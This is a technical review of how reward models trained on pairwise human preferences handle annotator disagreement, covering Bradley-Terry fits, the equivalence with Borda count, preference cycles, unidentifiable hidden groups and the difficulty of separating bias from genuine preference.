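If annotators split evenly on a pair of responses, the reward gap that best fits their labels under the Bradley-Terry model is zero. A well-fitted reward model should therefore give divisive pairs small gaps, though it would do the same for pairs on which annotators are indifferent. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 pairs they had used to compile their list of reasons for disagreement.

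The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Some were Bradley-Terry models, and others used regression to predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. For each type, one version learned from a single combined label per example and another from every annotator's label. They also tested two larger public reward models on MultiPref.

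The regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores had these average gaps:

| Pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.86 |
| Annotators diverged | 1.22 |
| Annotators diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on divisive pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs. For this model, that slightly overstates the similarity, since the divisive pairs' gap of 1.22 is about halfway between the gap for ties and the gap for agreed winners. But the pairs with the strongest disagreement had larger gaps than divisive pairs in general, although they should have had smaller ones.

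Training the Bradley-Terry model on every annotator's label made it generally less confident. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave to the response it preferred fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. Zhang and colleagues found that the reward gaps between responses still did not separate divisive pairs from agreed ones.

They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a developer flags every pair with a gap below some threshold as divisive. The curve plots the fraction of divisive pairs caught against the fraction of agreed pairs wrongly flagged, which both rise with the threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. For example, if two divisive pairs have gaps of 0.2 and 1.5 and two agreed pairs have gaps of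 1.0 and 2.0, the divisive pair has the smaller gap in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | Dataset | Accuracy on labels | AUROC for divisive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | MultiPref | 65.1% | 0.494 |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | MultiPref | 63.8% | 0.400 |
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | MultiPref | 66.3% | 0.458 |
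| Bradley-Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | HelpSteer2 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined labels | HelpSteer2 | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 67.5% | 0.481 |

Every model scores below 0.5, but most of the differences from 0.5 are too small to mean much. About 11% of MultiPref pairs have significant preferences on both sides, so a test set of 500 would contain around 55 of them, giving a margin of error of about 0.08. Only Nemotron is clearly worse than chance, meaning it tends to give larger reward gaps to divisive pairs than to pairs people agree on. It is safer to conclude that the size of the gap provides almost no information about whether people disagree.

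This result is worse than the running example would predict. In that example, the gap is 2.94 on easy pairs and only 0.36 on conflicting ones, so its size identifies the conflicting pairs perfectly. But the example allows only differences of +1 and −1. Suppose the same model meets a response that is 1 point less accurate than its rival but 3 points longer. Its gap is 3 × 1.29 − 1.65 = 2.22, so the model predicts that 90% of annotators will choose the longer response. If one group still judges by accuracy alone and the other by length alone, only 41% will. In a simple score, the gap grows with the size of a difference, even when people disagree about that difference. This may be one reason for Zhang and colleagues' result, since length was the most common source of disagreement in their data. A neural network could learn that very long answers divide people, but only with enough labels on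 such pairs.

Language models that compare two responses directly have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues used one as a judge on MultiPref, and it named a winner on 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often, on 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones.

### Low accuracy does not measure the conflict

Reward models often do poorly on human labels, but their error may not match the amount of disagreement in the data. Oprea and Bâra (2026) give a reason for this caution in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, where they tested ten language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. Using only the text, the models had ROC AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74. Here, ROC AUC (also called AUROC) measures how well the models separate chosen from rejected responses. The best model predicted 72% of choices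 correctly.

Oprea and Bâra then added each response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. The best ROC AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84, and the best accuracy rose to 83%. All four features come from the same text, so they add no information about the annotator. If the improvement is real, the earlier 0.74 reflected a weakness of the text-only models rather than the Bayes error.

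The improvement is surprisingly large, however. Chosen and rejected responses averaged 956 and 940 characters, and their refusal rates and similarity to the prompt were nearly identical. Yet adding similarity alone raised the ROC AUC from 0.74 to 0.79. Oprea and Bâra attribute such gains to interactions between features that are weak on their own.

The result also requires annotators to agree more often than earlier evidence suggests they do. By the formula in the previous section, 83% accuracy is possible only if two annotators would agree on at least 72% of pairs. The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues measured would limit accuracy to about 75%. That measurement is too uncertain to refute the new figure, but it is a good reason to wait for a replication.

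### Opposite preferences and surface features

When two groups have opposite preferences, their labels can cancel out, leaving the reward model to learn whatever other preferences the groups share. Liu and colleagues reported something similar from their initial experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2, where reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious correlations, such as a preference based purely on text format. They gave no figures and left the finding out of their main paper because they had not studied it enough.

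Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about detail, with one giving it a weight of 2 and the other −2. Both slightly like headings, with a weight of 0.2. If response A is more detailed and only A has headings, the first group chooses A 90% of the time and the second 14% of the time, so A gets 52.1% of the pooled choices. If A is more detailed but only B has headings, A's pooled share falls to 47.9%.

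The Bradley-Terry weights that fit these two figures are 0 for detail and 0.08 for headings. Everyone in the example cares ten times as much about detail as about headings, but the learned reward depends only on headings. The reward differences between responses are tiny, but a policy trained on this reward could increase it only by adding headings.

Liu and colleagues also found that a written specification of what to judge each pair on helped them avoid the problem, because they could use it to keep conflicting preferences apart. This supports the idea that the conflict caused the spurious learning, though they again give no figures.

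Their better-documented result is that, using an early collection of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million pairs without checking the labels did not improve on their starting model. Adding checked pairs did, and so did reversing the labels of pairs that had failed the checks. This is only indirect evidence about conflict between people, because the researchers had put all the pairs with human labels into an earlier stage and the 12 million pairs had none. They also measured success on benchmarks, whose pairs they describe as having a strong preference signal. A model can do well on such pairs without representing a minority's taste, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict annotation rules may not fully capture minority preferences.

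### Adding noise on purpose

Researchers can also control the amount of noise by starting with clean labels and corrupting them. Im and Li cite Gao and colleagues' *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) as evidence that language models can be highly sensitive to noise, and that this sensitivity varies between datasets. But in Im and Li's own results, described in the previous section, accuracy on examples that the model separates well falls only at high flip rates, roughly in a straight line towards 50%.

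The effect of label noise depends on the model as well as the data. Im and Li compared three Llama models on the same two behaviours. The instruction-tuned 8B model kept the examples furthest apart and tolerated noise best, while a 3B model did worst on both measures. For the harder behaviour, the distance was 7.2 for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 3B model. This may help explain why studies of noise reach different conclusions, since the same flip rate can be harmless for one combination of model and data and damaging for another.

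Im and Li injected two kinds of label noise. The first reversed each label with a fixed probability, and the second simulated uncertainty by dividing the true reward gap by a number ω before drawing the label. With a gap of 2, annotators choose the better response 88% of the time when ω is 1, but only 62% when ω is 4. Results followed similar trends for both kinds of noise. Neither moves the best decision boundary as long as the flip rate stays below one half.

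Training on human preference data is likely to go worse than this experiment suggests, for three reasons. First, Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF because it already contains a lot of noise, so their results show the effect of random flips alone. Second, they trained for only two passes through the data, and their theory covers only early training, before memorisation becomes a serious concern. Third, they flipped labels without regard to the content of the responses. Wang and colleagues tried standard methods for learning from noisy labels on HH-RLHF and found them poorly suited to preferences, because such methods usually assume this kind of noise.

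Im and Li suggest that their result also holds when the flip probability varies across examples, if the average rate replaces the fixed one. That may be true for their well-separated clusters, but it fails in the running example. There, a length bias that reverses only 6.4% of labels changes the winner on conflicting pairs, while randomly flipping 40% does not.

A developer who relies on held-out accuracy could also miss the damage, because the same biased annotators normally label the held-out data. The table gives the accuracy, in the running example, of the best possible classifier trained on unlimited data of each kind.

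| Noise in the training labels | Accuracy on new labels with the same noise | Accuracy on new labels without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77% |
| Reverse 40% at random | 55% | 77% |
| Convert 20% of votes for the shorter response | 74% | 68% |

Randomly flipped labels make the classifier score very poorly on the developer's own test, even though it has learned the right predictions. The length bias lowers accuracy by only 3 points on that test but by 9 points on unbiased labels. A developer choosing between the two noisy datasets by held-out accuracy would pick the biased one, because it scores much higher.

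## What a single reward means when annotators disagree

A reward model gives each response one score, even when annotators disagree about the response. That score combines their judgements in a way the developer usually hasn't chosen. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the combination matches the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

### Hidden context

Their analysis covers every kind of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. They write the value of response A as u(A, z), where z is the hidden context. For a given z, the annotator picks the response with the higher value, or chooses at random if the two are level. The reward model gets no information about z, so its training data show only the pooled preference:

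P(A over B) = share of contexts in which u(A, z) > u(B, z), counting ties as half

Because z can be anything hidden, the results below apply whether labels conflict because of different tastes, slips or merged instructions.

### Training ranks responses by Borda count

The Borda count of a response is its average probability of beating the alternatives. In the equivalent election rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels on uniformly sampled pairs, Bradley-Terry training gives response A a higher reward than response B exactly when A has the higher Borda count.

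The proof starts from the point where training has minimised the loss. There, the upward and downward pushes on each score cancel, so the model's predicted wins for every response A add up to its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(A) − r(C)) = Σ P(A over C)

Both sums run over all responses C. (Including A itself adds one half to each side.) The right-hand side is proportional to A's Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. A penalty on large scores adds another increasing term to the left-hand side, so the ranking stays the same.

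Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators prefer A to B, but B has the higher Borda count because every annotator prefers it to C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B ahead of A by 0.31, so the model predicts that 58% of annotators will choose B over A, although only 40% do.

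Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a simulation, using alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's value is its number. From 0.8 upwards, the value is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The average value therefore always equals the number, so the alternative at 1 is the best on average. But its value is zero half the time, so its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as that of the alternative at 0.45. The model's learned values closely followed the Borda count instead of the average.

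### How the choice of pairs affects the ranking

The theorem assumes that the reward model can give any score to any response. In practice, each response usually appears in one comparison, the scores depend on shared features, and a language model determines which responses appear. Training would therefore approach the Borda count ranking under ideal conditions, but a real reward model may rank responses differently.

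Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, drop the assumption of uniform sampling. They show that the ranking then follows a weighted Borda count, in which wins against frequently sampled alternatives count for more. Direct preference optimization also ranks responses this way. In the example above, A overtakes B when C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, even though the annotators' preferences stay the same.

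Even a small change in sampling can change how a learned reward ranks responses. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups that disagree about two responses, with a third response that neither group likes best. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first. The result assumes unlimited data, so collecting more can't fix this.

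They found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four answers. The third answer on the scale ranked first by Borda count, although it was each group's second or third choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative also changed the Borda winner. The example shows that the two rankings can differ, but not how often they do in preference datasets, because the researchers selected this question and people were describing their own plans rather than comparing responses.

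Hidden context also affects reward models trained on real preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. For each prompt, they compared the rewards for a harmful answer and a safe one. A model trained only on Bai and colleagues' harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of prompts, and one trained only on their helpfulness labels did so on 52.4%. Training on both sets, without recording which criterion each label used, gave 25.1%, about half the helpfulness-only rate.

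### Direction and intensity

A comparison records which response an annotator prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the service for most users but deprives low-income students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

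To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value if the chatbot shows the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it is better on average:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

If all users choose what is best for them, 80% of the labels favour leaving the information out. The best-fitting reward is then ln 4, or about 1.39, higher for leaving it out than for showing it. The labels would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 units from the information instead of 10.

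Labels reflect the strength of people's preferences a little, because people make more random errors when they care less. If each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of the high-income users choose to see the information anyway, as do nearly all the low-income users. The total in favour rises to 41.5%, still a minority. The logistic curve flattens quickly, so raising a person's preference gap from 1 to 10 adds only 27 percentage points to their probability of choosing the preferred response. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

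No calculation can recover how strongly users feel from these labels, because the same 41.5% would result if every user had a mild preference against the information, with a reward gap of −0.34. The average value of showing it would then be −0.34 instead of 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank responses by average value, even with unlimited data.

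The problem can also arise when no majority outvotes a minority with more at stake. In the example with three responses, suppose the majority values A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The averages are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. In every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average, but training still puts B first.

Borda count and average value do give the same ranking if hidden context affects every response in the same way. More precisely, Siththaranjan and colleagues require each response's deviations from its average value to be independent of the other responses' deviations and to follow the same distribution, with one further mild condition. Slips of attention might come close to meeting these conditions. The student-aid case doesn't, because leaving the information out has the same value for everyone, but people differ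 sharply on the value of showing it.

The Borda count may sometimes be a better target than average value because it ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's value for a response with its percentile among all the responses, which limits how much any one person can affect the result. They point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

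Developers who want to measure how strongly annotators prefer an option need more than their choices. They could ask for numerical ratings. A model fitted to these by least squares would learn the average rating, provided that everyone used the same scale. They could also time the annotators. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that people accumulate evidence for each option until they reach a threshold, so they decide faster when their preference is strong. If so, choices and response times together are enough to estimate the population's average preference. But the method also assumes that all annotators have the same threshold, and a cautious person may take longer than a hasty one whose preference is equally strong.

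### Why annotators may gain by misreporting

The Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. In the 60–40 example, most annotators like A best, but B wins because everyone prefers it to C. If the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40% and A would come first. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of the majority lied.

Voting theorists have long known about this weakness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF inherits it, though they don't show that annotators misreport. To misreport effectively, an annotator needs some idea of how other people will answer and an interest in the resulting model. A crowdworker paid by the task may have neither, but the risk could be greater when a developer trains on feedback from its own users.

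### Why no score can fit a cycle

A pooled preference can also be cyclic, as when three annotators with different rankings produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the version in which each of these majorities is two thirds. To fit all three preferences, each reward gap would have to equal the log-odds of 2/3, which is ln 2. Around the circle, they would add up to

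3 ln 2 = 2.08

But the reward gaps around any circle add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

No scores can satisfy both equations. All three responses have a Borda count of 50%, so the best fit scores them equally and predicts 50% for every pair. A classifier that reads both responses together could predict two thirds of the labels correctly, but the reward model does no better than guessing. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true shares.

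A cycle doesn't necessarily affect which response ranks first. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with four responses. Three of them form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of the others with 51% to 53% of the votes. It also has the highest Borda count, so a policy trained on the reward would still favour it. No reward can order the other three correctly, but that matters less if the policy rarely produces them.

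### How likely cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, some reward agrees with every majority preference if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Training won't necessarily find that reward. The 60–40 example has no cycle, and a reward that ranked A above B above C would match every majority, but Bradley-Terry training puts B first.

They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

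1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Dong and colleagues describe this result as being about a growing pool of annotators, but the quantity that grows in the theorem is the number of responses.

The theorem assumes that each annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses and that these rankings are independent random draws. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. With three annotators, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so they produce between six and seven cycles on average. At least one cycle is therefore very likely, even though about 94% of the sets have none.

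A more general version uses the Luce model, which gives each response i a positive weight λᵢ and builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. This version requires the weights to stay between fixed limits. A random annotator ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a single reward describes the whole population exactly. The cycles appear because only a few annotators vote. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles would disappear as more people voted.

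The result is therefore a good reason to expect cycles in datasets with a few votes per pair, but it doesn't show that preferences in the wider population are cyclic. The researchers also estimated how common cycles are by drawing random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixtures were cyclic. That is a share of all conceivable populations, and real ones may be more or less prone to cycles.

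### Two parts of the excess loss

A reward model can also fit badly because it gives different responses the same representation, the list of numbers it uses to describe a response. It calculates the score from the representation, so those responses must get the same score. Dong and colleagues separate this problem from disagreement.

They start with the excess loss, which is the model's average loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every pooled preference. The extra loss from predicting a probability q when the true share is p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

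D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For each pair, let p be the pooled preference, let m be the average pooled preference over all pairs with the same representations, and let q be the model's prediction. Then, averaging over pairs,

excess loss = average of D(p, m) + average of D(m, q)

The average of D(p, m) is the information the representation loses. The average of D(m, q) is the remaining loss, which arises because the scores don't fit even the averaged preferences. For the best possible scores, this remaining loss is disagreement that no single reward can express. The split is exact because q is the same for all pairs with the same representations, so only their average preference affects how well q fits.

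In the two-thirds cycle, a representation that distinguishes all three responses loses no information, so the whole excess loss of 0.057 per comparison comes from disagreement. If the representation merges A and C, the merged response beats B half the time, because A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time. Equal scores fit that average perfectly, so the part due to disagreement falls to zero. But the lost information now accounts for 0.057, so the total hasn't changed.

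Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators and on three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the representation kept more detail, the loss from missing information fell and the loss from disagreement rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Cycles alone can't explain a rise in the measured total. If a richer representation keeps every distinction that a simpler one makes, a reward model can ignore the extra detail and reproduce the simpler model's scores, so its lowest possible loss can't be higher. The rise must come from how the researchers built the representations, fitted the scores or estimated the loss. The decomposition is still useful for the narrower purpose of estimating whether a better representation could improve the fit or whether most of the remaining error is disagreement.

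The experiments also differ from ordinary reward modelling in several ways. The simulated annotators had cyclic preferences by design. The joke and sushi data came from ratings and rankings that the researchers converted into comparisons, and the main tests used a small sentence encoder instead of a large language model.

### Comparisons alone don't reveal hidden groups

Finding the groups of annotators and giving each its own reward could avoid the compromise, but this isn't always possible. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this for the case where each person supplies a single comparison, even with infinitely many people.

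In their setting, a person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the weights β differ between people. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, −β. If d is the difference in features between two responses, the share choosing the first response is

0.5 σ(β · d) + 0.5 σ(−β · d) = 0.5

This is true for every pair and every β, because the two probabilities always add up to 1. A population produces the same labels whether it is strongly divided over length, mildly divided over length, divided over tone, or indifferent to both.

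The proof relies on people with exactly opposite weights. It extends to any population that includes some of these people, since replacing them with a different pair of opposites leaves the labels unchanged. But it doesn't show that groups are always impossible to find. The accuracy and length groups in the running example aren't opposites, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to pick the best of three responses instead of two. They draw on a 2012 econometrics result that such choices are enough to recover the distribution of weights under mild conditions, given infinitely many people and enough variety in the responses. To see why a third option helps, suppose the responses have lengths of 0, 1 and 2, and that half the population puts a weight of 2 on length and the other half −2. The table compares this population with one indifferent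 to length.

| | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Any two responses | 50% each | 50% each |
| Short, out of three | 44% | 33% |
| Medium, out of three | 12% | 33% |
| Long, out of three | 44% | 33% |

Few people in the divided population choose the medium response, because almost everyone prefers one of the extremes. Comparisons of two responses can't show this pattern.

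An even split may also come from people who have no preference but must choose anyway. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) models each annotator as preferring one response, preferring the other, or having no preference but being forced to pick one of the two labels. If the labels are anonymous, no estimation method can separate these forced choices from lasting differences between people. Repeated labels from the same annotator provide more information, because someone with a firm preference should tend to repeat it.

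### When one compromise is acceptable

A single reward can still be a reasonable choice. Shirali and colleagues argue that developers need a single policy when they can't tell which type of user they are serving. They add that a single policy may be preferable even when personalisation is possible, if a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A chatbot's answer about the dose of a medicine, for instance, shouldn't depend on what the user prefers to hear.

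The next question is how to combine the groups' rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove, under weak assumptions, that if the combined reward for a response depends only on each group's reward for it, the combination must be a weighted sum. Any other rule could give different rankings for rewards that fit the labels equally well. The reason is that comparisons don't determine the zero point of a group's rewards. Consider a rule that picks the response with the highest reward for whichever group likes it least:

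| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest | Group 2 after adding 100 | New lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Response B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 1 |

Adding 100 to all of group 2's rewards doesn't change its labels, but it switches the rule's choice from B to A. The average favours A by 0.5 both before and after the change. Shirali and colleagues recommend weighting every user equally, since treating some as more important would need a strong justification.

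Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by protecting the worst-off group with a rule that minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much reward it loses compared with the policy that would be best for it, so adding a constant to its rewards doesn't change its regret. In the table, group 2 loses one unit under A and group 1 loses two units under B, so the rule picks A before and after the change.

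Both approaches assume that a unit of reward means the same thing in every group, but careless annotators produce smaller reward gaps than careful ones whose preferences are just as strong. Both also require information about the groups that anonymous comparisons may not provide. Shirali and colleagues confirm that the average reward can't be learned from anonymous labels, so even a developer who accepts the case for a compromise will get the Borda count from ordinary training.

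The difference between average reward and Borda count may not matter much. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for both short and long summaries and 1 for medium, whereas Borda count ranks medium first. But the Bradley-Terry reward for medium is only 0.013 higher than for the others, so a policy trained with a normal penalty for moving away from its starting model would barely change. A medium-length summary is also a tolerable compromise for most readers.

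The student-aid case is different because one mistake is much worse than the other. Each high-income student loses 1 unit if the chatbot shows the information, while each low-income student loses 10 if it doesn't. Showing it is better both on average and by largest regret, but ordinary training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The developer could avoid the compromise by having the chatbot ask whether a student needs financial aid.

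## Whether bias can be told apart from preference

In the running example, 40% of annotators judge only by length and choose the longer response 95% of the time. They may want long answers, or they may want good answers and take length as a sign of quality, in which case they might change their minds if someone pointed out the padding. A developer would want to follow the labels in the first case and correct them in the second, but the labels are the same in both.

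Suppose an extra unit of length is really worth w to an annotator, and a bias makes the longer response look better by a further b. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labels depend only on the sum w + b. Choosing the longer response 95% of the time fixes that sum at 2.94, but any division of it fits equally well:

| The annotator | True value of length (w) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants longer answers | 2.94 | 0 |
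| Doesn't care about length but mistakes it for quality | 0 | 2.94 |
| Dislikes length but badly misjudges long answers | −1 | 3.94 |

More labels would measure the combined effect of preference and bias more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much comes from each. Knowing who supplied each label helps when there are hidden groups of annotators, but it doesn't help here because the ambiguity exists even within one person's labels.

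### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a general version of this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume that behaviour results from a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all of a person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An annotator's planner is how they choose between two responses.

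An observer sees only a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so any remaining ambiguity can't come from a lack of data.

They then prove that every reward is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour observed. For example, an annotator who clicks on the longer response out of habit would do so whatever they wanted. Whatever an AI system does to serve this person, some reward that fits their behaviour therefore makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret.

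The obvious reply is that a planner like this is contrived, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour:

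- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's choices can't establish whether they like or dislike something. Any explanation that combines a reward with a planner predicts the same choices if the reward is reversed and the planner is changed to pick what it would otherwise have rejected, and describing both reversals takes very little extra code. For example, crowdworkers on Anthropic's harmlessness task chose the more harmful response, as instructed, and a developer knows to reverse those labels only because of the instructions.

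The final step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because describing real biases takes a lot of detail. In one study they cite, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify the size of each effect. People also disagree about which choices count as rational, so behaviour alone may not determine the right explanation.

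This conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't depend entirely on it. Even if the sensible explanation were among the simplest, its reversed version would be about as simple. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation takes a single symbol.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge each other's motives and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

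The Bradley-Terry model already makes such an assumption. It attributes every consistent tendency to the reward and every inconsistency to random error, which is the first row of the table above. The theorem therefore shows that the result of reward learning depends on an assumption that the behaviour can't confirm, not that reward learning is impossible.

A developer could instead assume, for example, that people choose better when they are better informed, then mark the errors and padding in both responses and ask the same annotators again. If the share choosing the longer response fell from 95% to 60%, 0.41 of the gap would count as preference and the other 2.53 as bias. The marks might have pressured annotators into choosing the shorter response, but most people would accept this test's assumption more readily than the assumption that annotators are never fooled.

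Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. Exactly opposite rewards can therefore lead to the same action. If we assume that Alice does what she wants when she knows Bob's cards, we can tell the two rewards apart by watching what she does then.

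Developers can also ask annotators for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, note that a learned reward often depends on features that happened to accompany the preferred behaviour in training. Their method uses the annotator's stated reason to identify the features that mattered. When the accompanying features changed, its reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines.

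Stated reasons are less useful against a mistaken belief. An annotator who takes padding for thoroughness will sincerely give thoroughness as the reason.

### What uncertain and inconsistent choices reveal

Difficult decisions can provide better evidence than easy ones. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The observer wants to learn how the doctor weighs two kinds of mistake. Treating someone who isn't having a heart attack costs c, and failing to treat someone who is costs 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected costs are

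treating: c(1 − q)

not treating: (1 − c)q

The doctor does best by treating whenever q is at least c.

If test results were always conclusive, q would always be 0 or 1, and every doctor would make the same decisions regardless of c. When results are uncertain, a doctor who worries more about unnecessary treatment needs a higher probability before treating. The probability at which the doctor switches therefore reveals c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that

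ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where p measures how common cases near the switching point are. With p = 1, estimating c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 74 decisions. If such cases are ten times rarer, it takes 738.

The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes, such as a rushed doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, the same formula applies. If not, c can still be recovered under further technical conditions, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Knowing only that the doctor's results are close to the best possible isn't enough to recover c, even with unlimited data.

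Preference labels on hard pairs are informative for a similar reason, since annotators with different priorities label easy pairs the same way. But Laidlaw and Russell's doctors follow a fixed rule, so the result shows that choices made under uncertainty are informative, not that inconsistent choices are. It also assumes that the observer knows the true probabilities. A developer might estimate how likely a factual claim is to be false, but there is no equivalent probability that one poem is better than another.

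Inconsistent choices can help in a different way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action that earns nothing and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worthwhile if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. Annotators who compare outcomes and never make mistakes will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing with either prize, so their labels can't show whether an agent should gamble.

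Labels contain more information if annotators sometimes make mistakes. Suppose all the rewards are a tenth as large and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. They then choose winning over playing safe 75% of the time when the prize is 1.1 and 71% of the time when it is 0.9. With enough labels, a developer can tell the two prizes apart, but only if mistakes become rarer as the reward gap grows. A bias that adds to the apparent value of winning would change the same percentages.

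### How errors in the annotator model affect the reward

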